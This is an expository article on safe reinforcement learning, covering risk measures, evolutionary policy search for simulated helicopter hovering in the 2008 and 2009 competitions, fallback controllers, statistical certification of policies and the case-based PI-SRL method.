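# Policy search in reinforcement learning: avoiding dangerous states with policies that are hard to inspect

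## How policy search works and where danger enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, either a program or a robot controlled by one, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Policy search is one family of reinforcement learning methods, which change the policy's parameters directly and keep the changes that improve its results.

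Errors that do little harm in a board game can be serious on a machine that can break or hurt someone, and a subfield called safe reinforcement learning developed to address this problem. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning policies that maximise expected reward in problems where it matters to "respect safety constraints during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" matters because safety during learning and safety afterwards are separate requirements.

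### A helicopter that has to hover

One example of a reinforcement learning problem is keeping a simulated helicopter hovering at a fixed point in the wind. The problem comes from a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, and *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) uses it as one of its test problems. At each time step, the helicopter's state consists of twelve numbers: three each for velocity, position, rate of rotation and orientation. The agent responds with an action, four numbers that set the controls. The simulator then calculates the next state, accounting for wind, and a reward that grows as the helicopter gets closer to its target point.

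An episode lasts 6,000 steps unless the helicopter crashes. It crashes if its velocity along any main axis exceeds 5 metres per second, if it drifts more than 20 metres away, if it spins faster than two turns per second, or if its orientation is more than 30 degrees off. Any such state is an error state, which damages the helicopter and ends the episode.

The agent's aim is a high return, the total reward over an episode. Often later rewards count for less:

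$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of the same reward now. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means those probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

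### Learning values, or searching for a policy

Many reinforcement learning methods derive a policy from estimates of how good each action is, instead of adjusting the policy directly. Q-learning, the best known of them, estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Finding that action is easy with four possible moves on a board, but with four continuous controls it is a search problem in its own right, which the agent faces 6,000 times per flight.

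Policy search starts at the other end. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues (2018), in *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers*, describe it as the optimisation of the parameters $\theta$ of a given policy $\pi_\theta$. The quantity to maximise is the expected return over all the trajectories $\tau$ (sequences of states and actions) that the policy might produce:

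$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau) \mid \theta], \qquad P(\tau \mid \theta) = p(s_0) \prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The designer has a say only over the last factor, the policy. The factor $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the physics of the helicopter and the wind, which the agent does not know. So nobody can calculate $J(\theta)$ from the parameters alone. Something has to fly, either the real helicopter or a model of it. (The two approaches also mix: many methods adjust a policy and learn values alongside it, to judge the adjustments.)

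The number of parameters depends on the kind of policy. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues mention a hand-designed policy with which a robot gets hold of a ball. It has only four parameters, and 672 trials were enough to tune them, but the policy is useless for any other task. A neural network, whose parameters are its weights, can represent good policies for many tasks, but the space to search is far larger.

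Policy search runs in a loop, whatever the policy. The algorithm proposes weights, the agent tries the resulting policy, and the algorithm scores the attempt and uses the score to choose the next weights. The simplest version starts with random weights, runs the policy $N$ times, and gives the average return to a general-purpose optimiser, which suggests the weights to try next. Neuroevolution chooses the next weights by mutating and selecting networks. Policy gradient methods use sampled episodes to estimate which small change to the weights would raise the return. Model-based methods use the recorded flights to learn how the helicopter responds, so the optimiser can test policies on that model instead of the real machine. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues note that most policy search algorithms need thousands of episodes to find an effective policy.

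### Crashes during training and crashes afterwards

Any of those episodes could end in a crash, because the algorithm learns that a set of weights is bad by trying it, and a bad set may wreck a helicopter. García and Fernández point out in their 2015 survey that, without outside knowledge, an agent must visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. This is true even of methods designed to learn which states are dangerous. In the 2012 helicopter trials, one such method needed around 3,000 episodes to form a usable estimate of risk, and its crashes became much rarer only after that.

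Danger enters again after training, when the chosen policy flies on its own. Its high average score in the trials does not guarantee that it is safe. Wind conditions may differ from those in the trials. If the policy was trained in a simulator, the search may have exploited the simulator's simplifications, a problem that García and Fernández describe as common in robotics. An average over a few flights is also poor evidence about rare events. A policy that crashes once in a thousand flights has about a 99% chance of completing ten test flights without a crash.

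Safety during training and safety of the final policy can exist separately. An agent that learns only from a fixed archive of recorded flights cannot crash anything during training, whatever its policy does later, while one that crashes ten thousand times in simulation may end up with an excellent policy. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts algorithms by which kind of safety they are designed for. Methods that limit the total harm over an episode are mostly designed to be safe once learning has settled, and only encourage safety before then. Methods that limit harm at every step are typically meant to guarantee safety during training as well. According to García and Fernández, the older methods that build risk into the objective were mostly meant to produce a safe final policy, and anyone who wants only that need not care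 much how the agent explores.

### What counts as risk

Researchers in this field have no agreed definition of "safe". *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists several competing ones. One calls an agent safe if it never reaches an unsafe state. Another requires that the agent can always return to any state it has visited, so that every mistake is reversible. An agent that crashes a helicopter, for example, fails this requirement. Comparing policies requires a numerical measure of safety, and four are common.

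The most direct is the probability of ending in an error state. Geibel used it in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001), as an alternative to the usual practice of equating risk with variance, and Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, developed it further. If $\Phi$ is the set of error states, the risk of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is

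$$\rho^\pi(s) = P(s_t \in \Phi \text{ for some } t \mid s_0 = s, \pi)$$

A policy that keeps the helicopter on the ground has zero risk, so risk is a useful measure only in combination with the return. The usual approach is to maximise the return subject to a limit on risk.

Expected cost generalises this. The designer defines a cost $c(s,a)$, a signal separate from reward that counts harm or unsafe steps, and sets a limit $b$ on its expected total. The result is a constrained Markov decision process:

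$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le b$$

Suppose the cost is 1 on entering an error state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting ($\gamma_c = 1$). The episode ends at the first error, so the total cost is either 0 or 1, and its expected value is the risk $\rho^\pi$. With discounting, the two are no longer equal. If $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a crash at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth as much as a crash at the start, so the discounted total is a poor measure of risk for a 6,000-step flight.

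A limit on expected cost also permits occasional large costs. A policy that has a cost of 0 on 99 flights and 100 on the next has an average cost of 1, and meets a limit of 1. Wachi and colleagues therefore distinguish such limits from stricter ones, which require the total cost, or the cost at each step, to stay below the limit with probability 1. The stricter limits usually give more safety and less reward. Gu and colleagues describe an intermediate form, in which the total cost must stay under the limit with at least a chosen probability.

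Variance of return comes from finance. It measures how widely returns scatter around their average, and a method can cap it, $\mathrm{Var}(R) \le \alpha$, or subtract it from the objective, $\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$, where $\beta$ sets how much steadiness is worth. The last candidate is the worst outcome. Under this criterion the best policy is the one whose least favourable trajectory is the least bad:

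$$\max_\pi \min_\tau R(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ ranges over every trajectory possible under $\pi$. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, judged the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive, since an event that almost never happens can dictate the whole policy.

### A grid in which steadiness is no protection

Cautious-sounding criteria such as variance and worst outcome can both fail to identify the safe policy. Geibel and Wysotzki show this with a small example, which García and Fernández reproduce in their 2015 survey. An agent moves north, south, east or west on a grid, but with probability 0.21 it goes in one of the other three directions instead of the one it chose. There are two goal squares, one right beside the error states and one in a safer part of the grid. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1. Everything else gives 0, including entering an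 error state, which ends the episode.

Without discounting, each episode returns 1 if the agent reaches a goal and 0 if it hits an error state. If $p$ is the chance of reaching a goal, the risk is $1-p$ and the variance of the return is $p(1-p)$. Four hypothetical policies illustrate the consequences.

| Chance of reaching a goal | Risk | Expected return | Variance of return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
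| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0 |

The policy that almost always ends in an error state has the lowest variance of all, because its outcome is nearly always the same. The policies with risks of 0.95 and 0.05 have the same variance. García and Fernández found that, in the grid itself, heading for the error states as fast as possible produced no more variance than heading for the goals. Subtracting variance from the expected return does not reliably help either. With a variance weight of $\beta = 3$, the policy that succeeds six times in ten scores −0.12, and the one that succeeds once in a hundred ranks higher, at −0.02.

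The worst return is 0 for every policy, because enough unintended moves in a row can lead any policy into an error state. The worst return therefore can't be used to choose between policies. In a related experiment that the survey reports, a worst-case learner in a world with a cliff and random slips became so pessimistic that its caution could do more harm than good.

A sensible designer would attach a penalty to error states, but this does not help worst return or variance separate safe policies from risky ones. If an error gives a reward of $-L$, every policy has a worst return of $-L$, so they are still tied. The variance becomes $(1+L)^2\,p(1-p)$, which is larger but still the same for risks of 0.95 and 0.05. The penalty does change the expected return, but the designer cannot tell from the problem in advance how large it should be. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and a square from which the nearer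 goal is two moves away, each move passing one error state, while the safer goal is six moves away with no error state near the path. If stray moves are equally likely in each direction, each step past an error state carries a 0.07 chance of disaster, and the short route has a risk of about 0.135. Ignoring harmless detours, its expected return without a penalty is about 0.78, against 0.59 for the long route. The agent takes the short route with no penalty or a penalty of 1, and switches to the long route with a penalty of 2.

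Setting a limit on risk turns the question into one that a person can answer. Geibel and Wysotzki used a limit of 0.13 on their grid, which the short route here narrowly exceeds. The grid here shows only that variance and worst outcome can miss the danger in problems with error states. Both measures are still useful elsewhere, such as in finance. The probability of error also has a weakness, because an agent that estimates it from experience must repeatedly enter error states, which is exactly what safe training should avoid. García and Fernández instead treated unfamiliar states as the risky ones, which requires some way to tell which states are familiar to the agent.

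### Numbers without a readable rule

A neural network policy is hard to understand from its weights. A small policy network for a helicopter might have one layer of 20 hidden units between twelve state variables and four controls, which makes 12 × 20 + 20 × 4 = 320 weights, not counting a few constants. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the twelve inputs and passes it through a fixed curve, and each control setting is a weighted sum of the 20 results. Nearly every weight has some effect on the action in nearly every state, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "level out when the tilt passes 20 degrees". Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the order of the weights but not the behaviour. Anyone can compute what the network does in a given state, but the weights contain no summary of what it does across a whole region of states and no record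 of which states the agent met in training.

The question is whether García and Fernández were right to argue, in 2012 and again in their 2015 survey, that designers can hardly build safe exploration into policy search because nobody can extract what the agent knows from a network's weights.

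## Evolving network policies from a safe starting point

Neuroevolution is a good test of that argument because it uses only the score each network earns, and no part of the algorithm represents danger. Even so, one research team evolved networks on a simulated helicopter during a competition and crashed only three times, because the search started from a safe policy and took only small steps.

### How a network evolves

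The search starts with a population of, say, fifty networks that share a layout but differ in their weights. Each network flies one episode, and its return is its fitness. The algorithm then picks parents, favouring fitter networks, and makes new networks from them. Mutation adds small random numbers to a copy of a parent's weights. Crossover takes some weights from one parent and the rest from another. The new networks each fly an episode and replace the least fit members of the population. Steady-state algorithms replace one or a few networks at a time, while others replace a whole generation at once.

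Crossover between two networks that hover safely can produce one that crashes. The order of the hidden units does not affect a network's behaviour, so two equivalent parents may have the same units in different places. A child that takes half its units from each parent may then have two copies of one unit and none of another. A single-layer network avoids this problem because it connects every input directly to every output and has no hidden units.

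Koppejan and Whiteson (2011), in *Neuroevolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Generalized Control of Simulated Helicopters*, applied neuroevolution to three versions of the hovering task. Their agent receives nine state variables instead of twelve, with the same four controls and the same crash limits. An episode represents ten minutes of flight with ten control decisions a second, which gives the 6,000 steps. The reward at each step is

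$$r = -\sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is the deviation of the $i$-th state variable from its target, so a perfect hover scores zero and everything else is negative. A crash costs the worst possible reward for every step that remains, and an immediate crash therefore scores about −10,000,000. A good policy loses a few hundred per episode.

With a penalty of that size, a network that crashes the simulated helicopter has almost no chance of becoming a parent, but selection acts only after the crash. Koppejan and Whiteson needed tens of thousands of episodes to evolve a strong policy in one fixed wind setting, and some of the networks they tried during those episodes destroyed the helicopter.

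### Seeding and small mutations

The competition software came with a baseline policy, a simple linear controller that never crashed in any wind but could not hold the helicopter close to its target. Population seeding builds the first population from mutated copies of such a policy instead of from random or zero weights.

Koppejan and Whiteson evolved single-layer networks and multi-layer networks whose connections human experts had laid out for helicopter control, starting each kind either from zero weights or from the baseline. Each of the four variants ran ten times in each of ten wind settings, for 400 runs in all. Seeding the search with the baseline sped it up for both kinds of network, and the seeded multi-layer network ended with the best scores. The unseeded multi-layer network had the worst average of the four because a few of its runs got stuck early at very poor policies.

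In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández warned that initialising an agent from prior knowledge may be very difficult or impossible if the agent uses a complex representation. The experts' network was small and orderly enough to avoid this problem. Koppejan and Whiteson gave each link from a hidden unit to an output a weight of 1 if a signal had to pass through it and 0 otherwise, and the network then reproduced the baseline policy. A designer would probably have to train a large network without such a layout to imitate the baseline, and the copy would be approximate.

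Seeding makes the first flights safe. Keeping the next ones safe requires a limit on how far each new network may depart from its parents. For a single-layer network the effect of such a limit is easy to calculate. If each control is a weighted sum of the state variables, and no weight changes by more than $\varepsilon$, then the control changes by at most

$$|\Delta a| \le \varepsilon \sum_i |s_i|$$

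Near the target every $s_i$ is small, so the mutated policy acts almost the same as its parent. The bound loosens as the helicopter drifts away, and an error there would do the most harm. A small difference can also accumulate over 6,000 steps if the new weights no longer damp an oscillation that the old ones damped.

Neither technique detects danger. The baseline is safe because its designers made it so, and small mutations preserve most of that safety because they leave most of the baseline's behaviour unchanged. A mutation is as likely to move the policy towards a cliff as away from it. García and Fernández therefore describe the reduction in damage as indirect. They add that exploration after such a start can lead to new states in which the agent has no information on how to act.

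In deeper networks, the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect, since later layers can amplify a tiny change in an early one. *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) makes smaller changes to weights that the network's outputs are more sensitive to. Suppose one weight multiplies an input of 20 and another an input of 0.1. Changing each weight by 0.01 moves the output by 0.2 and 0.001 respectively, so the first should mutate far less. These sensitivities are computed from the gradient of the outputs with respect to the weights, which requires no extra flights. With this operator, a simple genetic algorithm could evolve deep networks that ordinary mutation tended to break. "Safe" in the title means that a mutation leaves the parent's behaviour largely intact, even if the parent is heading for a crash.

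### The 2008 competition

In the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition, each test run had its own steady wind of up to 5 metres per second along each of two axes. An entry had to fly 15 runs of 1,000 episodes, and every episode counted towards its score, including those used for learning. The organisers released ten wind settings in advance for practice.

Evolving a policy from scratch takes tens of thousands of episodes, far more than the 1,000 in a test run, so Koppejan and Whiteson evolved their policies before the competition, one for each of the ten practice settings. At the start of every test run, they flew each policy once, then used the best one for the remaining 990 episodes. They first described this strategy in *Neuroevolutionary reinforcement learning for generalized helicopter control* (2009). The strategy won the competition without a crash, and every other entry lost at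 least a hundred times as much reward.

The strategy relied on an earlier check that multi-layer policies evolved for one practice wind did not crash in any of the other nine. Their scores in those winds were about ten times worse, but single-layer policies often crashed outside their own wind. Trying ten unfamiliar policies on a live helicopter was reasonable only because all ten had already flown in a range of simulated winds without crashing, and because the test winds came from the same range.

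A team from the Complutense University of Madrid took the opposite course and evolved its networks during the test runs, using the scored flights as fitness evaluations. *Learning Autonomous Helicopter Flight with Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Martín H. and de Lope, 2009) describes a method built for this competition. According to Koppejan and Whiteson, the Madrid entry used single-layer networks, started from the baseline policy, and restricted mutation and crossover to very small changes. It kept pace with the winner for about the first third of the test, but then crashes, three in all, dropped it to fourth place.

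Three crashes in 15,000 episodes is one in 5,000. That is poor for a competition in which a single crash can outweigh thousands of good flights, but it is remarkably few for an algorithm that was learning by random changes to network weights. Designers can evidently make exploration in policy search much safer without extracting anything from the network, if they have a safe policy to start from and keep the steps small. They pay for it in the reach of the search, and they still have no warning of which small step will be the fatal one. (In a later helicopter comparison, García and Fernández recorded more crashes for an evolutionary method than for their own case-based learner, all of them early in learning.)

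After the competition, Koppejan and Whiteson built a version that learned a model of the helicopter and evolved policies in it. The agent first flew one episode with a generic policy, which had been evolved without wind and had never crashed, then fitted the model to the recorded flight by linear regression. One episode of noisy data often gave a poor model, and over 100 test winds this version did worse than choosing among ten ready-made policies. It did better once the agent refitted the model after every flight.

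### The fallback that could not recover

The 2009 competition replaced the steady wind with one that rose and fell as a sine wave around a central value and could reach 10 metres per second. Both earlier approaches performed worse in it. The method that chose among ready-made policies crashed in about one in ten of its 80 practice runs. The model-based method never crashed in its 80 runs, but its equations had no term for changing wind, and its policies lost an average of 448 per episode, compared with 216 for the ready-made policies when they stayed in the air.

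Koppejan and Whiteson combined the two approaches. Their hybrid method began each run with the two ready-made policies that had never crashed in practice, flew each for one episode, and fitted a model to the data. It then evolved three new policies in the model, flew each once, and kept the best of the five.

Any of the three new policies might crash on its first real flight, so the agent had a guard outside the policy. Whenever position, velocity or rate of rotation along any axis left the range from −0.5 to 0.5, the agent handed control to a fallback policy for the rest of the episode. It also discarded the policy that had triggered the switch and evolved a replacement. The threshold was cautious, at a tenth of the crash limit for velocity and a fortieth of the limit for position. The fallback was the generic policy, which hovered better than the baseline and had seemed just as safe in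 practice.

The hybrid had the best score in 19 of the 20 test runs. The Madrid team's updated agent lost 85% more reward than the hybrid over those 19 runs. In the third episode of the twentieth run, the hybrid was testing a policy evolved in the model when the helicopter entered a dangerous state. The guard detected this and switched to the generic policy, which could not steady the helicopter. The crash lost the hybrid more reward than it had gained in all the other runs, so the Madrid team won.

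In every run that ended in a crash, the guard had given its warning well in advance, so the researchers concluded that the fault lay in the fallback. Evolution had selected this generic policy for accurate hovering in still air, and such a policy can be excellent near the target but useless at recovering from a bad position. The researchers replaced it with the crude baseline policy, which its designers had built only to stay airborne. With that one change, the hybrid flew 300 runs on 100 wind settings without a crash, and its score roughly matched the Madrid agent's.

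The crash rates that Koppejan and Whiteson report don't match their stated number of runs. They say that they tested each of the earlier methods in 60 runs, three on each of the 20 competition winds, and that the hybrid crashed in 1% of runs and the ready-made policies in 2.67%. Neither figure is possible with 60 runs, because one crash would be 1.67% and two would be 3.33%. Three and eight crashes in 300 runs would give the reported rates. The test of the baseline fallback also had 300 runs, so the percentages probably come from a sample of that size.

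On that reading, the ready-made policies crashed eight times, the hybrid with its original fallback three times, and the hybrid with the baseline fallback never. These counts are small enough that the differences could be due to chance. If the ready-made policies and the hybrid were equally prone to crashing, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would still occur about one time in five. If the fallback made no difference, a split of three to none would occur about one time in four. The stronger evidence for the baseline fallback therefore comes from examining the crashes, which showed that the failure occurred in the recovery. The 300 clean runs alone cannot rule out a small remaining risk.

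No one can say how safe the winning agent was, either. The Madrid team shared its source code, but the agent's behaviour also depended on weights from improvised training before the competition. The team could not supply those weights or enough detail to repeat the training. That leaves a record of 20 runs without a crash, which an agent that crashes in 1% of runs has an 82% chance of matching. García and Fernández credit the win to restricted mutation and to copying error-free teacher policies into the first population, citing Martín H. and de Lope. But that paper is about the 2008 entry, so it is unclear how closely the 2009 agent followed the same method.

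### When no single policy is safe everywhere

In both competitions, some policies, including the baseline, did not crash in any wind the organisers might choose. Koppejan and Whiteson designed a third task, the fully generalised task, to rule out such policies. It has no wind, but the helicopter itself changes from run to run. Twelve parameters that govern how it responds to controls and to its own motion vary independently around their usual values, each with a standard deviation equal to a fraction $\sigma$ of its usual value. When $\sigma$ is large enough, every policy crashes some of the possible helicopters.

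The agent still needs a generic policy for the first flight, since it has to gather data before it can model the helicopter it has been given. That policy should crash as few of the possible helicopters as it can. A policy evolved on the average helicopter often crashes the others, so Koppejan and Whiteson instead evolved the generic policy in simulation on a new random helicopter at every evaluation. This makes the fitness score very noisy, because a mediocre network tested on an easy helicopter can outscore a good one tested on a helicopter that is nearly impossible to fly.

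Repeated evaluation reduces the noise by averaging each network's score over $k$ episodes. At $\sigma = 0.2$, one episode per network gave good results. At $\sigma = 0.3$, one episode performed poorly, and two helped at first but then progress stalled. Good performance required at least five. But running five episodes for every network is wasteful when most of the population is plainly bad.

Selection races limit further episodes to networks whose selection is still undecided. In each generation, 50 networks compete for 20 places as parents. After every episode, the algorithm computes a confidence interval around each undecided network's average score. A network is selected once the bottom of its interval is above the top of at least 30 others' intervals, and eliminated once the top of its interval is below the bottom of at least 20 others'. Each network flies at most ten episodes.

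The usual interval for such races, the Hoeffding bound, assumes nothing about the scores except their range. After $t$ episodes and with confidence $\delta$, its half-width is

$$c = (a-b)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/(1-\delta))}{2t}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the best and worst possible scores. Here $a$ is 0 and $b$ is about −10,000,000, because a network might crash at once. With ten episodes and 95% confidence the interval extends 4.3 million in each direction, and no two competent networks could ever be told apart. Koppejan and Whiteson replaced it with a narrower interval that treats each network's scores as normally distributed.

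Assuming that scores are normally distributed made the races workable, but the assumption is weakest where safety is at stake. A network that crashes only rarely will probably complete its ten episodes without crashing, and the interval computed from its scores will then not reflect the risk of a crash. The paper acknowledges that the scores need not be normal and reports that the method performs well in practice.

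Races found better generic policies than a fixed five episodes per network, and found them sooner, at every confidence level tested. When the evolved policies were used for the first flight in 100 random helicopters, the policy from the races led to significantly better total scores than one evolved on the average helicopter ($p = 0.04$). Its advantage over fixed repetition was less certain ($p = 0.07$), because a few crashes made the scores vary so much. Neuroevolution here lowers the risk of the first flight but cannot remove it, and it requires the agent to know in advance how the helicopters vary so that it can practise on simulated ones.

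### Searching for the failures

Recent work gives evolution an explicit record of how policies fail, which the helicopter studies lacked. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines an evolution strategy with statistical model checking, which tests a system on random scenarios until the results support a stated level of confidence. Each scenario is a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, so anyone can replay a failure exactly.

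An evolution strategy keeps one set of weights $\theta$ and moves it according to the scores of many random variations. For each random vector $\zeta$ it tries both $\theta + \eta\zeta$ and $\theta - \eta\zeta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and shifts $\theta$ towards whichever scores higher. The score in SMC-ES includes the safety constraints:

$$h = J - \sum_p \left(\lambda_p C_p + \frac{\mu_p}{2} C_p^2\right)$$

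$J$ is the return, $C_p$ is the total violation of constraint $p$, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty weights $\lambda_p$ and $\mu_p$ during the search. The algorithm first searches for a policy with no violations on a small set of scenarios. The checker then tests that policy on freshly drawn scenarios. If any end in a violation, the algorithm adds them to the set and resumes the search. If well over 1,000 in a row pass, the checker certifies with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a safety violation or to a return below a declared minimum.

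This procedure produces tested policies without anyone inspecting the network's weights. The dangers found during the search are recorded in the list of failed scenarios, which people can inspect. But the crashes needed to compile that list all happen in a simulator, so the method doesn't protect a machine that must learn in the real world.

Curcio and colleagues ran the safety part of the same test on 25 published policies for simulated walking and hopping robots, most of them trained by policy gradients or related methods, and six passed. Their own method certified a policy for the hardest of these robots, a humanoid, and they write that it "never falls regardless of its initial state". The certificate is weaker than that, because it allows a fall in one scenario out of a hundred. By comparison, the hybrid that lost the 2009 competition crashed in about one out of a hundred runs, each 1,000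 episodes long.

Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, took certified policies out of the simulator. They trained very small networks, with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units each, to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor to a target point. Half of the policies had a built-in baseline. In these the action is the sum of the network's output and that of a fixed linear controller, so that the network only has to learn a correction:

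$$a = \pi_\theta(s) + \pi_b(s)$$

The comparison method trains the same networks using gradients and penalizes constraint violations. The table gives the number of network sizes, out of five, for which each method found a policy that passed the safety test.

| Task and control rate | Evolution | Evolution with baseline | Gradient-based | Gradient-based with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, 50 per second | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
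| Cart and pole, 100 per second | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Quadrotor, 50 per second | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor, 100 per second | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison somewhat favors evolution, because the gradient-based method ran for about three hours on one processor core, while evolution used up to 1,000 cores and could take more than ten hours on the quadrotor. Gradient methods also tend to need larger networks than these. Among the evolutionary results, the baseline clearly helped, and it also shortened training in the harder quadrotor cases.

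On the real quadrotor, the result was reversed. Cao and colleagues flew the best certified policy of each kind around a series of waypoints in an indoor cage. The policy evolved without a baseline completed the course, but the one with a baseline crashed at both control rates. They attribute the crashes to the baseline, a fixed controller they had derived from an approximate model of the aircraft. The controller performed much worse when the real aircraft behaved differently from that model. In a more detailed simulation using the manufacturer's model, where the mismatch was small, the policy with the baseline had flown better.

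A few flights with one policy of each kind are weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation fits the design. A seeded population can move away from its baseline as evolution finds better policies, but a controller added to every action is permanent. The network learned to correct the controller's errors only as they appeared in the simulator.

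## Telling familiar states from unfamiliar ones

An evolved network keeps controlling the helicopter when it drifts into conditions it has never flown in, and nothing in the network's output shows that the conditions are unfamiliar. García and Fernández considered this a clear disadvantage of evolution compared with their own method. They wrote in 2012 that with network weights "the extraction of knowledge about the known space by the agent is impossible", where the known space is the part of the state space for which the agent has relevant experience. In their 2015 survey, they concluded that the difficulty of extracting this knowledge from a network makes it "almost impossible to incorporate mechanisms for safe exploration during the learning process".

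The argument has several premises, each of which could be false independently. The first is that an agent must be able to recognize unfamiliar states to explore safely, because it has no grounds for trusting its own actions in them. The second is that a policy stored as a list of past cases makes this possible, since the agent can measure how far its present state is from the nearest case. The third is that network weights don't make this possible. An unstated premise is that the agent must get this information from the stored policy rather than from some other record of its experience.

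### A policy stored as a list of cases

The 2012 method is called PI-SRL, for Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning. Its policy is a case base, a list in which each case holds a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and an estimate $V(s_i)$ of the return that follows. In a new state $s$, the agent finds the nearest case by ordinary straight-line distance and performs the action stored there. If even the nearest case is farther away than a threshold $\theta$, the state is unknown. The risk function simply records which side of the threshold the state is on:

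$$d(s,s_i) = \sqrt{\sum_j (s_j - s_{i,j})^2}, \qquad \varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_i d(s,s_i) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

PI-SRL begins by cloning a baseline policy into a list of cases, which starts empty. In an unknown state, the agent follows the baseline policy and stores the state and action as a new case. If the state is known, the agent takes the action stored in the nearest case. When the list grows too long, the agent deletes the cases it uses least. In a pole-balancing task, the agent was using stored cases for almost every step after about 50 episodes.

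Simply recording the baseline doesn't work as well as PI-SRL. García and Fernández stored every step of 100 baseline helicopter flights, which produced 600,000 cases, but the resulting policy crashed continually. Small copying errors add up over a flight until the helicopter reaches states where the nearest case is a poor guide. PI-SRL had no crashes with a limit of 49,735 cases, probably because the imperfect copy is already flying while it learns. Its errors take it to the states where it needs more cases, and the baseline supplies them.

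In the second stage, the agent tries to improve on the baseline. It first flies the cloned policy to estimate $V$ for each case. Then it explores by adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to its actions in known states. Whenever it enters an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the agent returns to a known one.

After each episode the agent decides whether to learn from it. It discards any episode that scores more than 5% below the best so far, which normally excludes those that end in a crash. From the remaining episodes, it looks at each noisy action $a$ and computes

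$$\delta = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. A positive $\delta$ means the action turned out better than expected, so it replaces the action in the stored case. Unknown states from a good episode become new cases, with the baseline's actions and the returns that followed. The known space therefore grows only from flights that went well.

The designer sets $\theta$ to the average distance between successive states in a run of the baseline. The recommended procedure for $\sigma$ is to start very low and raise it until the policy is good or the damage is too great, so finding the right setting may cause some crashes.

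### What counts as near

For the helicopter, $\theta$ was 0.3. Suppose the case base holds a single case, a perfect hover with every state variable at zero. A helicopter half a metre from its target but otherwise steady is at distance 0.5, so its risk is 1, although it is in no danger. A second helicopter is at the target point but tilted by 29 degrees, one degree short of the crash limit. The simulator encodes orientation as three components of a quaternion, and for a tilt of 29 degrees their combined length is $\sin(14.5°) \approx 0.25$. The distance is below 0.3, so the risk is 0.

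More cases would correct the first answer but not the second, because extra cases can only enlarge the known space. The example assumes the agent uses the simulator's numbers without rescaling, as the distance formula suggests. In real flight, a steep tilt would usually come with speed and rotation, which would increase the distance. But the formula gives metres and quaternion components equal weight, and a designer has to check that they are equally important. García and Fernández assume that the known space contains no error states. They also acknowledge that straight-line distance suits only some problems, and they chose tasks where it had already worked.

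Familiar states can also become dangerous when the environment changes. In a simulated parking task, a cautious setting of PI-SRL caused no collisions when the steering noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. When the steering noise was raised to 0.3, the same cloned policy kept hitting the wall, even without exploration noise.

A later version, in García and Fernández's *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019), replaces the sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a risk function that rises continuously and is meant to express the probability of failure from a given state. It also uses advice from a teacher, which takes the place of the baseline in PI-SRL. The graded risk removes the arbitrary difference between a state at distance 0.29 and one at 0.31, but the method still needs reasonably smooth dynamics and a state space where straight-line distance is meaningful.

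### Early crashes and late crashes

García and Fernández compared PI-SRL on the helicopter with the Madrid team's evolutionary method, over 5,000 episodes and ten runs of each. The evolutionary method had the highest total reward, about $-7.13 \times 10^7$, but crashed significantly more often. PI-SRL with a high noise setting came close, at $-7.57 \times 10^7$. With a medium noise setting, PI-SRL never crashed, but its total reward fell to $-18.01 \times 10^7$. That is an average of about −36,000 per episode, which is worse than the high setting's −15,000 but far better than the baseline's −78,000.

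Evolution could achieve the higher reward despite its crashes because this experiment penalized crashes only lightly. A deliberately bad starting policy that crashed in nearly every episode averaged a reward of about −108,500, not much worse than the safe baseline. In Koppejan and Whiteson's experiments, an immediate crash reduced the reward by about ten million.

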